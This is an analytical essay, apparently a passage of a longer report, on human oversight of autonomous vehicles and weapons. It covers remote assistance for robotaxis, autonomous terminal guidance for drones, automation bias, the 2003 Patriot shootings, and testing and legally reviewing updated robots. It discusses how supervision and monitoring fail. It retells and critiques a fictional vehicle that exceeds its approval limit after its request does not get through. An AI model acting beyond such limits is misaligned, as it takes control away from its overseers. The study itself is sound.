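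All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. A Waymo car asked for help near a school bus, an assistant gave it wrong information, and the car then passed the bus although the bus's stop sign was out. The software's ability to reject advice is a weak safeguard if the car asked for help because the software couldn't interpret the scene.

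### Does oversight shrink because robots get better?

The taxis give the claim some support. Seventy people could not steer 1,200 moving cars, so the software must be doing nearly all the driving. Human Progress (2026), a website that collects evidence of progress, reasonably concludes that the cars are not secretly remote-controlled.

But the ratio alone doesn't show how well the cars drive. A company can also raise it by making its cars wait longer for an answer or by giving assistants quicker tools. Regulators can limit it too. Human Progress reports that Chinese authorities long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because they feared job losses among taxi drivers, and have since relaxed the rule. A Chinese fleet could therefore have had far more operators per car than Waymo's even with equally good software. To separate these causes, outsiders would need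 to know how often the cars request help, how long they wait and how often they should have requested help but didn't.

In war, at least three other pressures reduce human control: lost radio links, too few trained people and the speed of events.

### When the radio link fails

Small attack drones usually depend on a pilot who steers by live video. Jamming can cut this connection, as can a hill or building between the drone and the pilot. Even a working link may delay the picture by two or three seconds, according to CSIS, a long time when the target is moving. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only about 10% to 15% of the time, and that very skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%.

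CSIS reports that having software take over the final approach once the pilot has confirmed the target raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also reports that one or two drones are often enough for a task that used to take eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a 12% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%.

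The size of the improvement is less certain. CSIS describes it as three- to fourfold, although a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. The study relies on interviews and does not report the number of flights. It also counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success. Units may have used the new drones against easier targets or given them to better pilots. A large improvement is still plausible because the software removes an obvious weakness.

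Software that steers the final approach helps mainly because it needs no connection to the pilot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the connection survives the final approach in three flights out of ten, and the pilot then succeeds half the time, for an overall success rate of 15%. Software that succeeds 75% of the time without a connection raises that rate by 60 percentage points. A pilot with a perfect connection would succeed 50% of the time, so 35 of the 60 points come from no longer needing the connection and 25 from better steering.

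Control thus passes to the machine when the person can no longer exercise it. The software only has to perform better than a pilot with no picture, not one with a clear picture. Fibre-optic cables are another remedy, because they keep the pilot in control to the end. Countermeasures to these cables were already in development, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the U.S. Army War College.

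### Too few people

Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, and the officials who spoke to CSIS said it was necessary to remove people from direct combat. Automation also shortens training. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, while learning to fly one entirely by hand takes many hours of practice. An army short of skilled pilots therefore has a reason to use the software even where the link works well and a good pilot would do better.

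The change was still small when CSIS examined it. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

There are also too few people to watch all the drone video. VEZHA, a video service within Ukraine's DELTA system, ranks live drone streams by how much is happening in them, so that analysts spend less time on empty fields. Analysts still classify most of what they see, but they lose some control over what they see because the ranking affects which streams they watch. If the software overlooks a well-hidden vehicle, it may also move that stream down the list.

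### Too little time

Even in peacetime, some decisions have to be made too quickly for remote control. Waymo says a signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and a remote assistant in the United States. If the assistant needs a second to react, 1.3 seconds pass before the car can begin to brake on a remote command. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels 18 metres in that time. It therefore has to handle emergency braking by itself, but it can wait for a person's advice on how to get round a parked lorry.

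Military planners expect more and more decisions to be like emergency braking, where waiting for a person takes too long. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and possibly acts with full autonomy if war becomes fast enough. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or 7, and possibly to level 10.

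At such speeds, a human supervisor may be able to check only a small share of a system's actions. If the system starts a new action every 30 seconds and a careful check takes five minutes, one person could check only a tenth of them. The commander could slow the system down, but would then lose the speed the army bought it for.

The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use, and calls automation "not a replacement for human thinking". It also says that AI-assisted decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It has a new chapter on AI and more material on preventing harm to civilians. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that AI could help prevent such harm, for example by checking a planned target against public maps.

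The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and it also told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The first assurance describes present systems, so it doesn't contradict a doctrine about possible future ones. The department could also count fewer decisions as critical without changing the wording of that assurance.

The need for speed is also a less settled argument for autonomy than the loss of a radio link. A pilot whose link is jammed has already lost control of the robot, whereas the need for machine speed in most targeting is a forecast. People have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, but they usually have time to recheck a target that doesn't move, such as a building.

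### Command instead of control

Many governments and campaigners have demanded *meaningful human control* over weapons but have never agreed on a definition. Their proposals repeatedly call for trained operators, a real chance to intervene in time, reliable and predictable machines, and clear accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong goal for military robots and should be replaced with command, in which a person sets the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine chooses how to carry it out.

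Hepworth and colleagues take *mission command* as their model, which many Western armies already claim to practise. An officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues give three reasons to treat robots similarly. Enemies attack radio links, so a system that depends on constant supervision is fragile. Constant supervision also removes the advantage of fast decisions. They argue that accountability remains, because people still design the machine, approve it and order its use.

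They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and instructs the vehicle to request approval before making any change that adds more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2% to 3%, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7%, so the vehicle sends a request, but the message doesn't get through. The software takes the detour anyway, because the commander's broader aim was to save the soldier, and the commander approves it afterwards.

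The story illustrates adjustable autonomy well, since the vehicle's authority changes mid-mission when the link is lost. It also makes the case for command look easier than it is, because the soldier survives, the detour is safe and the commander agrees. The same software would have broken the same limit for the same reason if the detour had led into a minefield. An ambulance vehicle taking a wrong turn is also not comparable to an armed vehicle choosing the wrong target.

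Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which they accept does not apply to machines. They rate the machine's ability to handle the commander's intent, mission orders and independent initiative as "yes and no", depending on the context. They want designers to shape the machine's choices through constraints, preferences and joint training, and do not try to predict everything it will do.

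That last point weakens the proposal most. Under command, the human gives up the chance to intervene during the mission, so the other three elements of control matter more. If the machine isn't predictable either, only training and accountability are left, and both depend on the commander roughly foreseeing what an order will lead to. Human subordinates can ask what an order meant, recognise a situation their officer never imagined, or refuse an unlawful attack. A robot can do these things only as far as its designers anticipated them.

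Wider opposition concerns the weapons themselves rather than the word "command". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and calls them "morally repugnant". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. In UN negotiations, the group of experts on these weapons has switched to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is broad enough to fit both sides' positions.

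Once the link to an unarmed supply vehicle becomes unreliable, "command" probably better describes what people can do. Someone must still decide in advance whether the vehicle should stop and wait, turn back, or go on when nobody answers. A weapon that goes on could attack after the situation has changed, so the commander would need a much stronger reason to choose that option.

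## How well people supervise machines that rarely fail

Supervision works only if the supervisor notices the machine's mistakes and can correct them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a job makes both harder. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, but her argument applies just as well to a person watching robots on a screen.

Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are usually the hardest parts of the job, and automation has removed the easier work that operators used to practise on. She noted that experienced operators change a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. Unused skills fade, so experts who have spent years monitoring may control the plant like beginners again. They also take over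 only when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Suppose a remote operator steers delivery robots round parked vans 50 times a day. After a software update, the robots need help only about once a week, when there is ice or a damaged wheel. The operator now handles only the difficult cases, with one 250th of the practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Drone crews who learn only the autonomous functions may have the same problem.

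Checking the computer's decisions is also hard, because engineers install it to decide faster or better than a person can. The supervisor can't redo the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Feedback control can also hide a fault. If one of a robot's wheels starts to drag, the controller steers against it and keeps the robot on its line until the drag is too strong to correct and the robot suddenly veers off. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

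### Four ways to miss a mistake

*Vigilance decline* is the loss of attention during a long watch in which almost nothing happens. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively under these conditions for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Complacency* means checking less because the machine has been right so far. It depends on the machine's record, so a supervisor can be complacent in the first minute of a shift. Someone who reviews 200 decisions a day will find 20 mistakes a day if the robot errs in 10% of cases, but only about one a week if it errs in 0.1%. After a month of finding so few, a supervisor can reasonably spend less time on each check and more on other work, which is why complacency is hard to cure by telling people to be careful.

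*Automation bias* affects how people respond to a particular output from a machine. They may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act on a problem because no alarm has sounded (an error of omission). People can make either error while alert and watching the screen.

*Situation awareness* is up-to-date knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. A supervisor who loses it may respond to an alarm at once and still choose the wrong action. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a remote assistant who opens a robot's video feed may have a few seconds to understand the situation.

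These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Shorter shifts help with vigilance, though they do little about complacency that has built up over months. An alarm gets a bored supervisor's attention but doesn't show what happened in the previous five minutes. People who rely on alarms may also stop looking for faults that don't trigger them.

### What the experiments measured

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and the results. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, −1 means that it always went with a lower score, and 0 means that there was no pattern.

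| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus helped while it worked but hurt when it failed, as Bainbridge had predicted, though the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also selected the action. In those, the first two correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

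Most of the participants were students with a little practice rather than people who had supervised the same machine for years. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of experiments reasonable, but they have doubts about applying this meta-analysis, like other laboratory results, to complex systems. Evidence from drivers who supervise partly automated cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine conflicting studies in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some had found that drivers looked away from the road far more often with the automation on, while others had found that supervising it took about as much mental effort as driving.

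Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

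Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In practice rounds the average participant got 2.65 of 5 aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

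Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

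The difference is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people were in. The groups also took the test at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

Neither experiment tested how well people supervise a machine that rarely fails, since the advice was wrong about half the time. The design also left out errors of omission, which are likely to be the more common kind when a robot works well for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, both groups would probably do worse with a consistently accurate machine.

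### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar and classifies them with software. During the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired on eleven targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, and three of the aircraft's crew members died.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They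 fired and killed both men in the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

Several faults had led the system to classify the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and to receive no IFF reply from it. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and they were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and little idea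 of what else was in the air.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising threats in general, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms.

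In the second shooting, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, does not give the time that crew had, and the full report is classified. The summary does explain why such mistakes were likely. The system ran largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and at one misclassification per million observations, three million would produce three false missiles. The person detector had the same problem with empty frames, on a much smaller scale.

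*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) examines the human side of the Patriot missile system for the US Army Research Laboratory. The general who requested the work complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and their "absolute trust in automation". The second complaint fits the Tornado case much better, because the Patriot crew was alert and looking at the right symbol. They followed a wrong classification and lacked the information that might have made them doubt it, which suggests automation bias combined with poor situation awareness.

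Hawley mostly blames decisions that other people had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training never included this warning. Over 25 years, the crew's job had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, while training still consisted largely of rote drills. The Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people. Its own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Kahn and colleagues say that if an organisation instructs people to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the fault is the organisation's and not a bias of the individual operator.

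A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when a US Navy ship mistook an American fighter over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both airmen ejected safely.

### How many mistakes get through

If a robot errs in a share e of cases and its supervisor catches a share c of those errors, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

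e · (1 − c)

Suppose a robot errs in 10% of cases and its supervisor, who is used to finding mistakes, catches 90% of them. Then 1% of cases end in an uncorrected error. Engineers improve the robot until it errs in only 1% of cases, but the supervisor, who now rarely finds a mistake, pays less attention and catches only 30% of them. Uncorrected errors now occur in 0.7% of cases, so a tenfold reduction in the robot's errors has reduced uncorrected errors by only 30%.

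The improved system is still better in this example, and would be no worse than before even if the supervisor caught nothing. With a smaller improvement, the system can get worse. If the robot's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and the supervisor's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 1% to 1.5%.

These numbers are invented, and the measurements needed to apply the formula to a real system are hard to get. Engineers need the robot's error rate in the conditions where it will be used, and the catch rate of ordinary supervisors late in a shift, months into the job, when they do not expect a test. An error counts as caught only if the supervisor stops it in time. A single catch rate may also be misleading, because snow or smoke that makes the robot's detector fail can also make the supervisor's picture useless. Engineers need to count serious errors separately,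 because preventing nine scratched boxes does not make up for failing to prevent one injury.

Rare errors also make the catch rate slow to measure. If a robot errs in 1% of cases, a trial of 1,000 cases contains about ten errors. A supervisor who catches three of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the supervisor catches 30 of 100 errors in a trial of 10,000 cases, the range is still about 21% to 40%.

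### Remedies

Practice with planted errors addresses both complacency and lost skills, and also provides the missing measurements. A supervisor who sees one real error a week could get several realistic planted ones a day. Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The review of aids with varying accuracy gives this idea some indirect support, since people made fewer bias errors when they could not count on the machine.

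Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the real system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Engineers can avoid this by planting errors in simulated or recorded cases and telling the supervisor afterwards which errors were planted. She also recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither method covers faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, which would offset some of the savings on staff.

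Displaying the machine's uncertainty should help people decide when to look more closely. In the nine-country experiment, describing an AI adviser as well tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The cadets responded more strongly, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the advice's accuracy. A detector that gives a snowy tree trunk a high confidence score could mislead attentive supervisors in the same way. A display that makes people check the evidence themselves is probably safer than one that only shows a percentage, and Kahn and colleagues cite research that supports this.

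Giving each person fewer robots leaves more time for each one, but the evidence that this improves supervision is weak. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the number of tasks people had to handle at once made no clear difference to the trade-off. Having fewer robots can also give people less practice. If each robot needs rescuing once every 100 hours, a person with ten robots handles a rescue every 10 hours, while a person with one robot handles a rescue every two and a half working weeks. Reducing the number of robots per person makes most sense where supervisors are so overloaded that they approve requests without reading them.

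Requiring approval only for irreversible acts is meant to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. If a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take about 83 hours. If only ten of them are irreversible, the checks take 50 minutes. No experiment described here tested this rule directly. The meta-analysis supports part of it, since people coped better with breakdowns when they still helped choose the action. The Tornado case shows its limits, because people did make the irreversible decision to launch the missile. Approval is of little use unless the person has time, independent information and permission to say no.

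### When human review makes things worse

Everything so far assumes that a supervisor can only remove errors. A supervisor can also overrule a machine that was right. Call the chance of this f, for each correct decision. The total share of errors is then

e · (1 − c) + (1 − e) · f

With the better robot above (e = 1%, c = 30%), the supervisor does more harm than good if f exceeds about 0.3%, or one wrong intervention per 330 correct decisions. With the worse robot (e = 10%, c = 90%), the limit is one in ten. So as the robot improves, its supervisor has to become far more careful about interfering, while the supervisor's skills are fading. The limits shift if one kind of error does more damage than the other.

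There is evidence that people overrule good systems. Kahn and colleagues write that when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with the computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work.

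The cadet experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. They seem to have included rounds in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI, because the number of rounds they analysed roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected good advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

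Delay can be as harmful as a wrong intervention. Bainbridge accepted that some failures happen too fast for people and need a reliable automatic response. She thought that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board still recommended more human control, because it expected future wars to mix missiles and aircraft even more. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but the Patriot crew would have seen the same symbol on their screen for a real anti-radiation missile, and the same delay could then have killed them.

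## Testing and approving a robot that keeps changing

A supervisor catches only some of a robot's mistakes, so engineers try to find as many as they can before the robot is used. They put one version through trials, count the failures and decide whether its record is good enough. If the robot's software then changes, even for the better, that record applies to a version no longer in use.

### How many trials it takes

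Suppose a company wants to show that its delivery robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings of the yard. If the robot fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all:

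0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, engineers often estimate the number of trials as n ≈ 3/p, where p is the failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives about 30,000 trials. If the test plan for the 1-in-1,000 rate allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995.

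The test can reject good robots. A robot that fails on average once in 2,000 crossings is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing all 2,995 without a failure. Passing also doesn't mean that a robot has a 95% chance of being good enough. As with the person detector, the share of passes that are correct depends on how many of the tested robots were good enough to begin with.

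A yard crossing takes under a minute, so 2,995 of them take less than 50 hours. If a 20-kilometre supply run takes two hours, the same number of runs takes about 6,000 hours, or 25 days for ten vehicles driving day and night. Drone designs in Ukraine reportedly change every six weeks, so a drone test of that length could take more than half the time before the design changes.

The assumption that test trips are independent is often the weakest one. A hundred trips over one dry road on one afternoon share the same light, surface and map, so a robot that completes the first will probably complete the rest. A clean record from July, however many trips it contains, doesn't show how the robot will perform at other times of year.

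### What carries over after an update

Retraining can change a neural network's output for any input, so a cautious tester would set the count back to zero after every update. Engineers can keep some of the old evidence if they can show how much of the robot's behaviour has stayed the same. Two versions that choose the same action at every step of a run will end it the same way, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

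where d is the chance that the two versions act differently at some point in a run. Engineers can estimate d by feeding recordings of the old version's runs into the new one and comparing the actions. Nobody has to judge whether an action was good, and no vehicle has to leave the garage. If 2,995 independent recordings produce no difference, d is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the new version's failure rate is below 2 in 1,000. The confidence in that combined figure is only 90%, because each half of the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong.

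Suppose the new version acts differently from the old one in 5% of runs. The formula then gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the failure rate, which is too high to be useful by itself, but the comparison has also identified the runs that need new tests. If the robot gets through 299 of these runs without failing, its failure rate in them is below 1%, and they add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate is then at most 0.15%, and the new test needs only a tenth as many trials as the original.

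In practice, retraining shifts nearly every output slightly, so engineers have to decide how small a difference they can ignore, and small differences can add up once the robot is moving. The recordings are also from the past, so they can show that the new version behaves like the old one on last month's roads, but not in conditions that weren't recorded.

Frequent updating weakens the standard in another way. If a team submits 20 versions that each have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 runs, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A tester who sees only the version that passed will overestimate its reliability. The team therefore has to report how many versions it tried, or the tester has to require more trials of each.

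### Checking an update

A *regression test* runs the new version through a fixed collection of past cases to check that it still handles them. This is the best protection against losing a rare skill, such as an emergency manoeuvre needed in one run out of a thousand. If the new version passes 299 different emergency cases, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies, so these failures would affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. Ordinary trials would need about 299,000 runs to include that many emergencies. But the collection contains only problems that somebody has recorded or imagined, and a team that reuses it for every version will gradually tune the robot to those cases.

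Engineers can run as many trials as they want in simulation, including crashes that nobody would stage with a real vehicle. A failure in simulation gives them something to investigate, but a clean record is evidence about the real robot only as far as the simulator matches the world. The Delft racing team's simulator was good at predicting lap times but poor at predicting crashes, which matter more in a safety test.

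In a *staged release*, engineers send the new version to a few robots first. Suppose five robots get it and each makes 20 runs a day. If the update has raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within three days. If the rate has doubled, the chance is 45%, and if it has not changed, the chance is still 26%. Engineers can therefore catch a severe decline quickly but can easily miss a moderate one. They also learn little about how the update performs in places where the first five robots do not work.

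After the full release, monitoring continues the trial under real conditions and with far more runs. In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for the Australian defence department, Pilling (2015) recommended a flight-recorder approach, in which the machine logs its decisions and what led to them against a common clock. Such a log helps explain the failures that people find, but it omits faults that no sensor registers, and it is lost if the recorder burns with the vehicle.

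Someone also has to plan the monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials, each from a different Pentagon AI project, about guidelines that encourage real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the office that teaches these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so the other projects are unlikely to be much better prepared.

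*Rollback* means restoring the previous version when the new one does badly. It prevents further harm but doesn't undo the damage already done, and a robot out of radio contact keeps the faulty version until it returns. The old version may also be useless by then if the opponent has changed its equipment, so rollback is safest where conditions change slowly.

Rollback requires a record of which version each robot was running and what went into that version. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and main datasets they use to write or test software. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These rules cover code written by AI tools, not policies that robots learn. A learned policy needs such a record even more, because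 people can't interpret a changed parameter the way they can read a changed line of code.

### Freeze it, bound it or let it learn

All these checks require a finished version of the model. An army or a company can guarantee one by freezing the model in use and releasing new versions only after tests. Every robot in use then runs the same model the testers approved, so a trial of one copy applies to all of them. When one fails, engineers can replay its recording and find the same fault in the rest. Crews also have time to learn how the machine behaves. But the approval can become outdated. The detector in the earlier example fell from 90% to 60% as soon as the opponent altered its vehicles, even though its parameters had not changed since approval.

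A second policy lets the robot adjust itself within limits that engineers have tested. The Neural-Fly drone adjusts a few coefficients, and Kumar and colleagues' walking robot adjusts its estimate of the ground conditions. Engineers can test such a robot across the whole permitted range, and it adapts to wind or ice in seconds, when no engineer could help. A run-time monitor can keep the rest of its behaviour within set limits.

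Testing every combination of settings works only when few settings can change. If five coefficients may vary and testers try each at a low, middle and high value, there are 243 combinations, and running 2,995 trials of each would take almost 730,000 trials. Ten coefficients give 59,049 combinations. With more than a handful of coefficients, engineers need a proof instead of trials, and nobody has such a proof for a network with billions of parameters.

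Supporters of open-ended learning can reply that evidence about a frozen robot also goes out of date, because the world changes even when the robot doesn't. In a war the world may change faster than a learning robot does, and a robot that has lost its radio link can't wait for an update. Testers could also examine the learning procedure instead of any one robot it produces. They could start 2,995 copies in simulation, let each learn for a simulated month in different surroundings, and count how many became unsafe.

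Running a learning procedure through simulated months is a reasonable way to test it, but the result depends on those months resembling real ones, and an opponent can choose some of what the robot experiences. Ordinary experience can mislead the robot too. Suppose people step aside all 200 times a delivery robot keeps rolling toward them. The robot may learn not to slow down, which would improve its measured performance, but it could then hit a blind person who doesn't know to move.

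A robot can be allowed to adapt in some functions and not in others. Bounded adaptation makes sense for grip, balance and compensating for damaged motors, because the robot can measure its own errors within a fraction of a second. Target recognition lacks that feedback, since a robot that attacks the wrong vehicle may never receive a sign that it was wrong. For target recognition, it would be hard to justify anything but a frozen model, replaced as often as people can test new versions.

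European civil law leaves this choice to the manufacturer but can make it expensive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. The paper also argues that those who deploy an AI agent can't excuse themselves by saying its conduct was unpredictable, because unpredictability was part of the risk they could foresee. Such liability gives companies a reason to limit learning, but it applies after someone has been hurt, whereas the law on weapons requires a decision beforehand.

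### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

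Reviewers have to consider, among other prohibitions, the two in Article 51 of the protocol, which forbids attacks with weapons that an army can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects it can't limit as the law requires. Whether a robot that recognises targets passes this review depends on its error rates in stated conditions, so the lawyers rely on the same trials as the engineers. If an update changes the error rates, those trials may no longer support the legal conclusion.

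Article 36 does not define "new". The 2006 guide to these reviews from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a weapon as new if it was modified after passing a review. Read literally, this would require a legal review of every software update. Under a narrower reading, a weapon needs another review only when its function changes.

Some cases are easy under either approach. Correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen doesn't change the weapon, but adding vans to the list of things it attacks clearly does. Retraining the same detector on winter images is harder to classify. The detector's function is the same, so the narrower reading requires no review, even though the false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles may have risen fivefold. A sensible trigger for review would be a measured change in what the weapon attacks or misses, whatever the engineers call the update.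 Lawyers would then also not have to review most small corrections.

A weapon that learns in the field changes without anyone deciding to modify it, so no moment for review arises. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) conclude that using such a weapon would be illegal, because the state could not ensure that it would remain lawful, as Article 36 requires, and because its unpredictability would breach Article 51.

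The conclusion is persuasive for a weapon that can learn new targets, but it goes too far if it covers every kind of adaptation. A missile whose fins adjust to the wind within proven limits also changes its own parameters in use, but lawyers can review those limits. The important legal question is whether the learning can change what the weapon attacks or how far its effects spread.

### The American rules

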